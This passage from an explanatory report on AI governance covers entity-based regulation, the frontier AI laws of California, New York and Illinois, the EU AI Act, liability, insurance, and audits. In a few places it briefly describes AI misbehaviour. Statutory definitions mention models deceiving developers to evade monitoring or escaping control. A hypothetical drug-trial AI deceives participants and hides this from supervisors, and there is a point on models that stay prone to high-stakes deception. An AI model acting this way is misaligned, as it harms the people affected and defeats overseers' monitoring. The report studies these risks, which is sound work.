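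Placing duties on companies can also avoid the question of what counts as a new model. Developers continually adjust their models and combine them with other software, so a rule that requires a report on every new model must define how large a change makes a model new. California's current law, for example, requires reports on "substantially modified" models and requires large developers to explain how they decide when a modification is substantial enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan instead propose that a company report at regular intervals on any major new abilities in anything it is training, storing or running, and report immediately if it makes an especially risky decision in between.

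### Three hard cases

A company-based law would exempt a small firm that spends $50 million a year, however dangerous its model. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard this as perhaps the more worrying of the two objections they consider. They reply that the largest developers will still pose their own risks, so a law for those companies will be necessary even if not sufficient. If only a manageable number of smaller firms built dangerous systems, a second company-based law could cover them. If the ability to build them spread widely, governments might consider strict controls on who may possess or use powerful models, but such controls would endanger personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they "do not have any very good answer".

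A threshold of $1 billion covers the companies most likely to produce a dangerous ability first, but it may miss those that reproduce it later. This is a large gap, since Maiwald and colleagues needed at most about $80 to undo the filtering of a protein model.

A developer might try to evade company-based regulation by splitting $1.8 billion of research equally among three subsidiaries, at $600 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long experience of this tactic. Banking regulators treat companies under common control as one, labour law has a test for businesses that operate as a single enterprise, and courts can sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners. There are also so few frontier developers that an attempt at evasion would be easy to notice.

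The reply works for subsidiaries, but it doesn't help if researchers leave, find their own investors and spend $600 million a year at a company their former employer does not control. That company is exempt because it is independent, which brings back the problem of the small firm.

Ball and Ramakrishnan do not discuss open-weight models separately. A company-based law could still do a good deal before such a model is released, for instance by requiring the developer to test how easily users can remove the safeguards. After the release, most people who hold copies will be far below any spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan come closest to addressing this problem when they recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models, if dangerous abilities spread. That would limit the damage without requiring anyone to find the copies.

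### What legislatures have chosen

Legislators have mostly mixed the approaches. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws with the same two thresholds, one for a model's training compute and one for a company's revenue. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer", with further duties, if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. California's law is in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The other two are the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the penalties in the Illinois law, SB 315.

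The European Union's AI Act has use-based rules for areas such as employment and separate rules for general-purpose models. The table covers only the rules for general-purpose models.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework | $1 million per violation | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 |
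| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar reports and framework; report incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also file ownership and contact details | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones; $1,000 a day for a missing filing | Final version signed 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Similar to New York, with whistleblower protection. Large developers must also pay for a yearly independent audit | Same as New York | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits start on 1 January 2028 |
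| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Any general-purpose model; further duties for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | Document the model, summarise its training data and have a copyright policy. With systemic risk, also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026; models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |

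Under the state laws, a *critical safety incident* includes any death or injury resulting from theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The laws define *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. These laws don't cover everyday harms, such as those from a biased hiring tool.

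The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to an earlier version of SB 53, partly to avoid overburdening start-ups, and the final law raised it to $500 million. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's original bill applied to models that had cost more than $100 million in compute, but the final version copies California's two groups of developers. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025, she wrote that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports.

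Many of the duties in the state laws concern the company. A large developer's framework must cover its internal governance, how it protects unreleased weights from its own staff as well as outsiders, and the risks of using its models internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan had described this kind of law, which is triggered partly by models but places duties on the company, as a possible step towards full entity-based regulation. But the state laws don't cover all of their examples, since the required contents of a framework include the security of model weights but not secret algorithms.

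Revenue is also a different test from research spending. A laboratory that spends $2 billion of its investors' money on research and sells nothing would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger, but under the state laws it would be an ordinary frontier developer with no duty to publish a framework. In California and New York, it would have to report incidents but would not face the main civil penalties for failing to, because those apply only to large frontier developers.

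California's SB 53 includes a legislative finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The law counts making a model available for copying or modification as deployment, so the original developer of an open-weight model must publish a report. Someone who downloads the model and fine-tunes it with little compute does not appear to be a frontier developer, because the definition covers only those who have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations.

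The EU set its compute threshold at a tenth of the American figure. The number matters less there because, as the Center for Data Innovation notes, the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the European Commission can amend the thresholds as algorithms and hardware improve. In California, a state department must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

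The penalties differ far more than the triggers. For a company with yearly revenue of $10 billion, the maximum European penalty is $300 million, while a first violation in any of the three states costs at most $1 million.

All three state laws require a large developer to follow its own framework, and California can fine one that doesn't. None sets a minimum standard for what the framework must achieve. Illinois's auditors will assess internal controls and whether a developer has followed the rules on frameworks and reports, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it. ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to adequately address the risks of frontier AI. The EU's duty to reduce systemic risks comes closer to such a requirement.

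### Federal attempts to override state laws

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Since then, New York has finished its law and Illinois has passed one. The firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that these two states and California have in effect created a national standard, because frontier developers operate nationwide, including in those states.

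Congress could pass a law that overrides state AI laws, which lawyers call *preemption*. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

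Under that wording, a court case could depend on whether the court looks at what triggers a law or at the duties it imposes. Developing a model triggers SB 53, but a state could argue that the law's duties on whistleblowers and internal governance target the company's conduct. A law about how employers use hiring software would have a better chance of surviving, so the states might lose their frontier laws and keep the use-based rules that Ball and Ramakrishnan consider more burdensome.

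A Senate draft that followed in September would regulate both companies and individual models. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The executive branch may already be using a similar blocking power without such a statute. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal legislation, says the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria".

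By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these proposals, and the state laws still stood. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that has contested every federal move to override them since December 2025, says no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The state laws let developers meet the incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has approved. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits.

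## Liability for AI harms

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to take certain steps before anyone is hurt. Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, usually applies afterwards. It can still change what companies do beforehand, because they know they may have to pay. It also lets them choose how to respond. A company that expects lawsuits over its chatbot's advice can retrain the model, hire more reviewers or stop serving teenagers, and it will probably pick the cheapest way to reduce its expected costs.

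Suppose a company spends x on precautions, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident does harm h, the total expected cost to society is x + p(x)h. In the survey *Liability for Accidents*, the economist Shavell (2005) defines the best level of care as the x that minimises this sum. A company that has to pay h after every accident bears the whole sum itself, so it has a financial reason to choose that level. The court only has to measure the harm. It needn't know which precautions work, which is useful when even the developers are unsure.

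### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Under *negligence*, an injurer pays for the harm it causes only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable, while under *strict liability* it pays however careful it was. Negligence is the usual rule, and Shavell writes that courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

*Product liability* covers harm from defective products. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one item, such as a badly assembled car, while a design defect affects the whole product line. A model's faults are almost always in the design, since every copy has the same weights. American courts often judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits, a test close to negligence. Some instead apply a stricter test, asking whether the product was as safe as consumers expect.

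The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most when a model is dangerous despite every reasonable precaution. Suppose a release would earn a developer $5 million and cause $10 million in expected harm that nobody knows how to prevent. The developer would lose money on the release under strict liability, but under negligence it may owe nothing, because it took all the care that courts usually consider. The law professor Gabriel Weil therefore favours strict liability for frontier AI.

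Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that a court can find the release itself negligent. (Tort law covers most claims for accidental harm.) One precedent is a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, in which a judge wrote that people shouldn't play cricket where it creates a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because developers collect only part of the benefit their models bring to society. If they had to pay for all the harm, they might withhold models that do more good than harm. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would deal with this by subsidising the benefits directly. That is cleaner in theory, but a government would have to identify the benefits and pay for them.

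### The cheapest cost avoider

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that courts make the *cheapest cost avoider* pay, meaning the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. At Kenwood High School, that was arguably the school district, if handling cancelled alerts better would have cost less than building a classifier that never mistakes a snack for a gun. When a model deceives its users, the cheapest cost avoider is the developer, since nobody else can retrain the model.

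Shavell points out that the idea assumes one party can prevent the accident alone. Often it is cheapest for two parties to take precautions, such as a developer reducing false alerts and a school checking the alerts that remain. Negligence rules can lead both to do this if courts set the right standard for each. Under *comparative negligence*, for example, a careless injurer and a careless victim share the loss according to their fault, so each can save money by being careful.

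### When liability works better than regulation

A legislature can also require precautions directly. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four things that determine which approach is better:

- whether companies or public authorities know more about the risk
- whether the injurer could pay for the full harm
- whether anyone would sue
- what each system costs to run.

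Developers know far more than any agency about their own models, which is an argument for liability. Weil adds that regulators can make companies adopt established safety practices but are less able to make them look for new ones. But liability can also give developers a reason to learn less about their models' dangers. Ramakrishnan explains that a record of worrying test results may help a plaintiff prove that the model caused the harm. It may also show that the company knew of the danger, which could lead to *punitive damages*, an extra payment meant to punish and deter. So a developer might prefer not to run the test, but a regulator could order it.

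The most serious difficulty with liability for catastrophic risks is that the developer may be unable to pay for the harm. For example, a developer with $10 billion in assets might have a model with a 1 percent chance each year of doing $100 billion of harm. It could reduce that chance to 0.2 percent by spending $500 million a year.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
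| Expected harm to society | $1 billion | $200 million | $800 million |
| Expected loss to the developer, which can lose only its $10 billion | $100 million | $20 million | $80 million |

If the developer spent $500 million, society would gain $800 million but the developer would save only $80 million, so on financial grounds it does nothing. Lawyers call such an injurer *judgment-proof*, because it can't pay what a court would order. Shavell (2005) shows in a formal model that judgment-proof injurers also take part in the dangerous activity too often.

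Under strict liability, this developer would need more than $62.5 billion in assets before the precaution paid for itself. Under negligence, if the precaution counts as reasonable care, a developer that takes it owes nothing after an accident. It therefore saves the full 1 percent of its assets, which lowers the threshold to $50 billion, still five times what this company has.

Ramakrishnan considers this a significant advantage of negligence, but the example in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* also shows its limits. A developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1 percent risk of that harm, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5 percent, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1 percent. With the basic programme, the developer's expected cost is at most $60 million,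 which is the $10 million plus a 1 percent chance of losing its $5 billion. It would therefore pay for the advanced programme if that were enough to escape liability, but not for the comprehensive one, even though this would reduce expected harm by a further $800 million.

Some people who suffer harm never sue. The Black patients whom the health-risk algorithm scored too low had no way to know that a different training label would have got them extra care. Others know they were harmed, but suing would cost them too much. In an example from Shavell, a victim would have to spend $200 in legal fees to sue over a $100 harm. The victim doesn't sue, so the injurer has no reason to spend the $1 that would almost certainly have prevented the harm. AI systems that do small harms to many people may fit this pattern. Deaths and serious injuries are much more likely to reach a court.

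Running costs are harder to compare. A liability system spends most of its money after something has gone wrong, while a regulator has to inspect safe companies as well as dangerous ones, so liability usually costs less when accidents are rare. But there are few frontier developers, so inspecting them all would cost little compared with the harm at stake, and trials about neural networks need expensive experts.

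The four conditions favour liability for serious injuries to identifiable people by companies that can pay, and regulation for catastrophes and for harms that victims can't detect. A legislature can use both. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), this is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little about the risk and some injurers escape paying. Weil still wants liability to play the central role. Weil's article was a reply to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), which on Weil's account treats tort law mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives.

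### Compulsory insurance

One remedy for judgment-proof developers is to make them insure against the whole harm. If the developer with $10 billion had to carry $100 billion of cover, a fair premium would be about $1 billion a year. The precaution would reduce the premium to $200 million. The developer would then spend $500 million on the precaution to save $800 million in premiums, as society would want.

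This depends on the insurer being able to see the precaution and lower the premium for it. If it can't, Shavell warns, compulsory insurance weakens the developer's incentive to be careful, because the developer pays the same premium either way and the insurer covers the loss. Economists call this *moral hazard*.

Insurers have a mixed record of making their customers safer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gathers examples of insurers that enforced safety codes, audited their customers and paid for safety research. Others charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, expects a broad insurance requirement covering routine claims to do little good, and recommends a narrow one for catastrophes, with a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers.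 Joint ownership would give developers a reason to monitor each other, since they would all pay for one company's disaster. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it owns alone, because the developer would still carry the risk itself.

The main objection is that insurers would struggle to price the risk, because AI catastrophes have no history of claims from which to set a premium. Insurers also prefer many independent losses, so that good and bad luck average out, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists independence among its criteria for an insurable risk. If thousands of businesses use the same model, one fault could bring thousands of claims in the same week. Perhaps no insurer would sell $100 billion of cover at a price the developer could afford.

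If a developer can't persuade an insurer to cover its system, or raise enough capital to insure itself, compulsory insurance works as a ban on deploying that system. Weil accepts this, and admits that the arrangement is partly regulation. It gives underwriters much of the power that a licensing agency would have.

A government could provide the cover instead. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers above a computing threshold pay a fee for each training run, based on how dangerous experts think the run is. The experts include the developers, and a scoring rule meant to reward honesty pays respondents more when their answers are surprisingly common. The fee is in effect a tax on expected harm, and such a tax can influence a company that could never pay for the harm itself. Shavell gives the example of a firm with $100,000 that has a 1 percent chance of causing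 $1 million in pollution damage. The firm couldn't pay for the damage, but it could pay a tax equal to the expected harm, $10,000.

The United States set a discouraging precedent when it charged nuclear operators for similar protection. It multiplied each plant's maximum power output by a fixed amount, regardless of how carefully the operator ran the plant. Trout offers the survey as a way to avoid this mistake, but acknowledges that it needs more testing. Developers would also have an obvious reason to understate the danger, so each developer's fee might have to be calculated without its own estimate.

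### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's other remedy is to make developers pay punitive damages for the risk of a catastrophe, even if it did not happen. Suppose an AI system that runs a drug trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures them and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury decides that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so Weil would award each participant $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. A court might be able to collect $2 billion after a near miss like this, whereas it could not collect $1 trillion after a catastrophe.

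American law makes this difficult. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and here they would be 200 times the ordinary damages, a multiple that courts may find unconstitutional. Weil thinks that state courts or legislatures could change the rule on malice and recklessness. Trout also doubts that juries could estimate such risks consistently, and suspects that developers would consider it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good safeguards. On the problem of estimates, Weil reasonably replies that a regulator also has to guess how large the risk is, and must do so earlier, before anyone has seen how the system fails.

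A $2 billion award is also too low unless nearly every deployment this dangerous leads to such a lawsuit. If only one in ten does, the developer's expected payment is $200 million for a risk that costs society $2 billion. The jury would have to award $20 billion to correct this, which would bankrupt many developers and bring back the original problem.

Developers might also learn to prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe, for instance by training a model out of petty deception but leaving it prone to deceive when the stakes are high. Weil concedes this in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. Weil proposes higher damages for the kinds of accident whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. That is sensible, but juries would have to settle a question on which safety researchers disagree. Weil was still presenting punitive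 damages in February 2026 as part of a package with strict liability and compulsory insurance, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

### The European directives

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone injured by an AI system has to prove that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it, and the company then has to disprove it.

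The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but abandoned it. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, sees both measures as recognition that people harmed by AI are at a disadvantage in gathering evidence. The surviving directive corrects this only for certain kinds of harm, mainly injury, damage to property and loss of data. Someone rejected for a job by a biased system still has to rely on other laws.

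### Chatbots in American courts

American courts are working out case by case whether a chatbot is a product. The leading ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued the maker of the Character.AI app after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations.

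That line is hard to draw for a chatbot because its design determines much of what it writes. The ruling also came before any trial and doesn't bind other courts. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that Character.AI has since settled. A settlement pays the family but leaves open whether the app was defective and whether it caused the death.

According to Stan, courts have also refused to let chatbot companies rely on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. More than 20 lawsuits were pending against OpenAI alone by June 2026. Their contents are allegations until a court rules on them:

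- The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. They also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week to launch its GPT-4o model a day before a Google release.
- Florida, the first state to sue OpenAI, alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that has contributed to mass shootings and suicides. It wants to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.
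- Three suits that Tech Justice Law, a group representing the plaintiffs, announced in October 2026 concern the suicide of a 15-year-old and two adults who say that ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis. The group expects them to join a combined proceeding in San Francisco called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*.

In the Raine case, OpenAI answered that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and had taken reasonable steps to make it safe. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer defended a model's dangerous behaviour by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. This weakens Weil's worry that negligence law would excuse unpredictable behaviour, though a company might still make that argument after a more unusual accident.

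OpenAI's defence is different when a user has attacked other people. A woman suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A duty to warn would affect the model less than it would affect the company's monitoring and its dealings with the police, which also came into question after the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada.

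Congress could settle some of these questions, for instance by enacting the duty of care in the Senate draft of September 2026. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties have also called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when someone misuses them. The senators argue that liability would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents. Neither proposal had become law by early December.

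Criminal liability would partly overcome the limit on what a company can pay. An executive who would risk the company's $10 billion may be less willing to risk prison, and Florida's claim against Altman personally could have a similar effect. Personal liability could also give executives more reason to avoid learning about dangers. Ramakrishnan suggests countering this by making directors personally liable after a catastrophe if they had not hired independent investigators to look for such risks.

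### Proof when several parties contributed

Suppose an American developer publishes an open-weight model, and a company in another country fine-tunes it into a medical chatbot. A clinic there puts the chatbot on its website. A patient forgets to mention an allergy, follows the chatbot's advice and ends up in hospital. Tran, who discusses a similar case, thinks the local company that deployed the chatbot would be the clearest target for a claim, while the foreign developer's responsibility is legally unsettled. The patient may not know which country's courts to use.

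Each party can blame another. The developer can argue that fine-tuning damaged the model's safeguards. This is plausible, since O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning even on ordinary Wikipedia text can do so. The app company can argue that the original model was at fault. The clinic can point out that it trusted its supplier, and all three can add that the patient left out the allergy.

Under negligence, the patient has to show both that one of them was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. Suppose the developer skipped a safety test that would have caught the fault 40 percent of the time. Courts usually require that the test would more likely than not have prevented the injury, so the patient loses, as does everyone else with the same injury, and the developer pays nobody. Yet if the fault arose separately in each case, the test would have spared 40 percent of them.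 If a single fault injured them all, there is a 40 percent chance that the test would have protected every one of them.

Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction" rule to make such cases easier for plaintiffs. If a model does something that would be a serious crime or wrong if a person did it, such as encouraging a suicide, the jury could infer without further evidence that the developer was negligent. This would help plaintiffs who can't find an expert witness, since many people who understand frontier models have worked for the developers or depend on them for access. But the rule mainly helps prove carelessness. The patient would still have to connect the injury to the developer's model, and bad medical advice may not be flagrant enough for the rule to apply.

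A legislature could avoid much of the dispute by making one party liable for all the harm. Trout would make developers strictly and exclusively liable for uninsurable risks, because developers are few, well informed and relatively rich. Victims would know whom to sue. But for everyday harms, the same rule would remove a deployer's reason to be careful. If only Omnilert could be liable for what happened at Kenwood, the school district would save nothing in damages by improving how it handles cancelled alerts.

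Holding a developer liable depends on records as well as rules. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can log what the model wrote and who asked for it, but the victims of a cyberattack that used a downloaded model may never find out which model it was. Ramakrishnan observes that this rewards developers for publishing a model's weights, the riskier kind of release, because it leaves less evidence against them. Under negligence, a careless decision to publish the weights could count against the developer, but only if a victim can identify the model.

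## Oversight bodies and public accountability

A lawsuit needs a victim who knows whom to sue, but a public body can investigate without starting from a particular injury. If the law allows, it can ask every large developer for records of accidents and near misses, question the people in charge and penalise companies.

A definition by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, helps to show which bodies can really do this. For Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), *accountability* is a relationship between an actor and a *forum*, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. It has three parts:

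- The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum.
- The forum can question the actor.
- The forum can judge the conduct, and the actor may face consequences.

Bovens requires only that the consequences be possible, but he holds that without that possibility the actor is merely supplying information. The consequences can range from bad publicity to a veto over the actor's decisions, and they can come from someone other than the forum. Ombudsmen and audit offices, for example, usually can't enforce their recommendations, so they depend on a parliament to put pressure on the responsible minister. Similarly, after the false alarm at Kenwood, Maryland's inspector general for education relied on the school district to carry out the recommendations.

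Publishing information is not enough to make a developer accountable, because a safety framework posted on a website is addressed to no one in particular and the developer can ignore any questions about it. DeepMind's outside reviewers examined its safety case closely but could not make the company answer them.

Bovens points out that so many people contribute to a decision in a public institution that an outsider can't tell who is responsible for it. This difficulty applies equally to AI companies. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, or the person at the top, or each individual for their own actions. The last option is the fairest but needs the most evidence.

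### Regulators that can demand answers

The United States has no general AI regulator, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), its consumer protection agency, can investigate unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. On 30 September, Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the FTC was investigating both companies, amid scrutiny of security incidents that had recently come to light. The agency has since confirmed that it issued subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

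An anonymous source described the FTC's document demands to AI companies to Axios for *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). On 26 October, the day Anthropic pitched its planned share offering, the FTC also demanded testimony from the company's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

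This inquiry has all three of Bovens's parts. The companies have to produce documents, executives have to answer questions, and the FTC can take a company to court. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has comparable powers, which it has used in its inquiry into X. An investigation can affect a company before it ends, even though it is not a finding that anyone broke the law. Anthropic has said this inquiry could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models.

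The FTC's remit is narrower than its powers. Its request for marketing materials suggests that it wants to compare what the companies promised with what they did. This approach works well against a developer that exaggerates its safeguards, but less well against one that openly admits its model is dangerous and releases it anyway, and it may also lead companies to promise less.

An investigation usually starts after something has gone wrong. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, wants governments to have basic information earlier. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes that developers register each frontier model before they deploy it. They would disclose its size, the computing power and data used in training, the tests they had run and any dangers they knew of. The government would keep this information confidential and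 would not require the model to pass any tests. Business customers would face penalties for buying an unregistered model, so foreign developers would also have to register to sell to them. If officials learned of a serious danger, they could suspend the registration and quickly stop most commercial use.

Hadfield also proposes registering AI agents so that people harmed by one can trace it to a person or company to sue. This would help a supplier cheated by an agent, but it would do little for the victims of an attacker who runs a downloaded model and has no reason to register it.

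### Incident reports and government testing

A duty to report incidents, like those in the Californian, New York and Illinois laws, gives a forum information, which is the first part of accountability. For the other two parts, someone needs the time and knowledge to ask why the incident happened, and the legal power to require a repair. If the only penalty is for failing to report, a company that reports the same accident every year still complies with the law.

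Britain and the United States both set up government testing institutes after the release of ChatGPT to study the risks of generative AI. Their staff can test a model themselves and ask its developer informed questions, so they are well placed to judge it. But both institutes began with access that developers granted voluntarily, and a bad result had consequences only if the developer or another part of government chose to act. An institute that relies on voluntary access also has to worry that a developer will respond to harsh criticism by withholding its next model.

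A legislature could make testing compulsory and give the institute power to punish. But Dean Ball, who co-wrote the case for entity-based regulation, explains in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that companies need to trust that a body won't use what they share against them. Separating the testers from the enforcers would preserve some of that trust, though someone would then have to make sure the enforcers hear about the worst results.

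### Independent audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts verify developers' claims about safety and security and compare the developers' practices with relevant standards. The auditors would have secure access to information that the public can't see. They would examine the whole company, including models that only its own staff use, for much the same reasons Ball and Ramakrishnan give for regulating companies.

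The proposal defines four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditors take on trust.

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the auditors can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on information the company provides | Mostly how a particular AI system behaves | The best existing practice; recommended as a minimum for frontier AI |
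| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company | Recommended soon for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Deeper access, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Risks across all relevant systems and processes, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough access to check for deception independently | That the company has not deceived them about anything important | Not yet feasible |

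Depending on the level they are examining, auditors might look inside the model, study how the company trained it, check where computing power went, read governance records and interview staff. Each kind of access could answer a different question. Meeting records might show whether a safety case influenced a release, which DeepMind's reviewers couldn't determine. Computing records might reveal an undisclosed training run. To protect trade secrets, a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

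Developers could still get a flattering audit. Suppose an unsafe company has a 20 percent chance of passing any one audit. If it privately commissioned five audits with independent errors and published only the best, it would have about a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8^5) of getting at least one pass. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees financial auditors in the United States.

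Audits can also go out of date quickly, since a developer may change its model or software within days of one. Brundage and colleagues propose that a finding lapse automatically when its assumptions stop being true. They would combine thorough periodic reviews with automated monitoring in between, and add extra reviews after a major release or incident. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 suit things that change slowly, such as who can stop a release, but are a poor guide to how the current model behaves.

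Even a good audit supplies only explanation, questioning and a judgement. Consequences have to come from somebody else, such as an insurer that might refuse cover or a health service that might buy only from audited developers. Under the proposal, the company's board and sometimes a regulator would see the full report, while the public might get a shortened version. If the board files a bad report away and the regulator never receives it, the company has not been accountable in Bovens's sense.

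### Human checks and the right to contest

As a safeguard, many governments have an official check each decision an algorithm recommends. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies that require such oversight and concludes that people are generally unable to do the checking expected of them, and that the promise of a human check makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty tools. Part of the difficulty is that reviewers have many cases to get through on a tight schedule, as Green remarks in *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (University of Michigan Ford School, 2025).

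The doctors corrected little of the health-risk algorithm's bias, which fits this account, but the district reviewers promptly cancelled the Kenwood alert, which does not. Human checks can evidently work, at least when trained people have one clear picture to judge and time to look at it.

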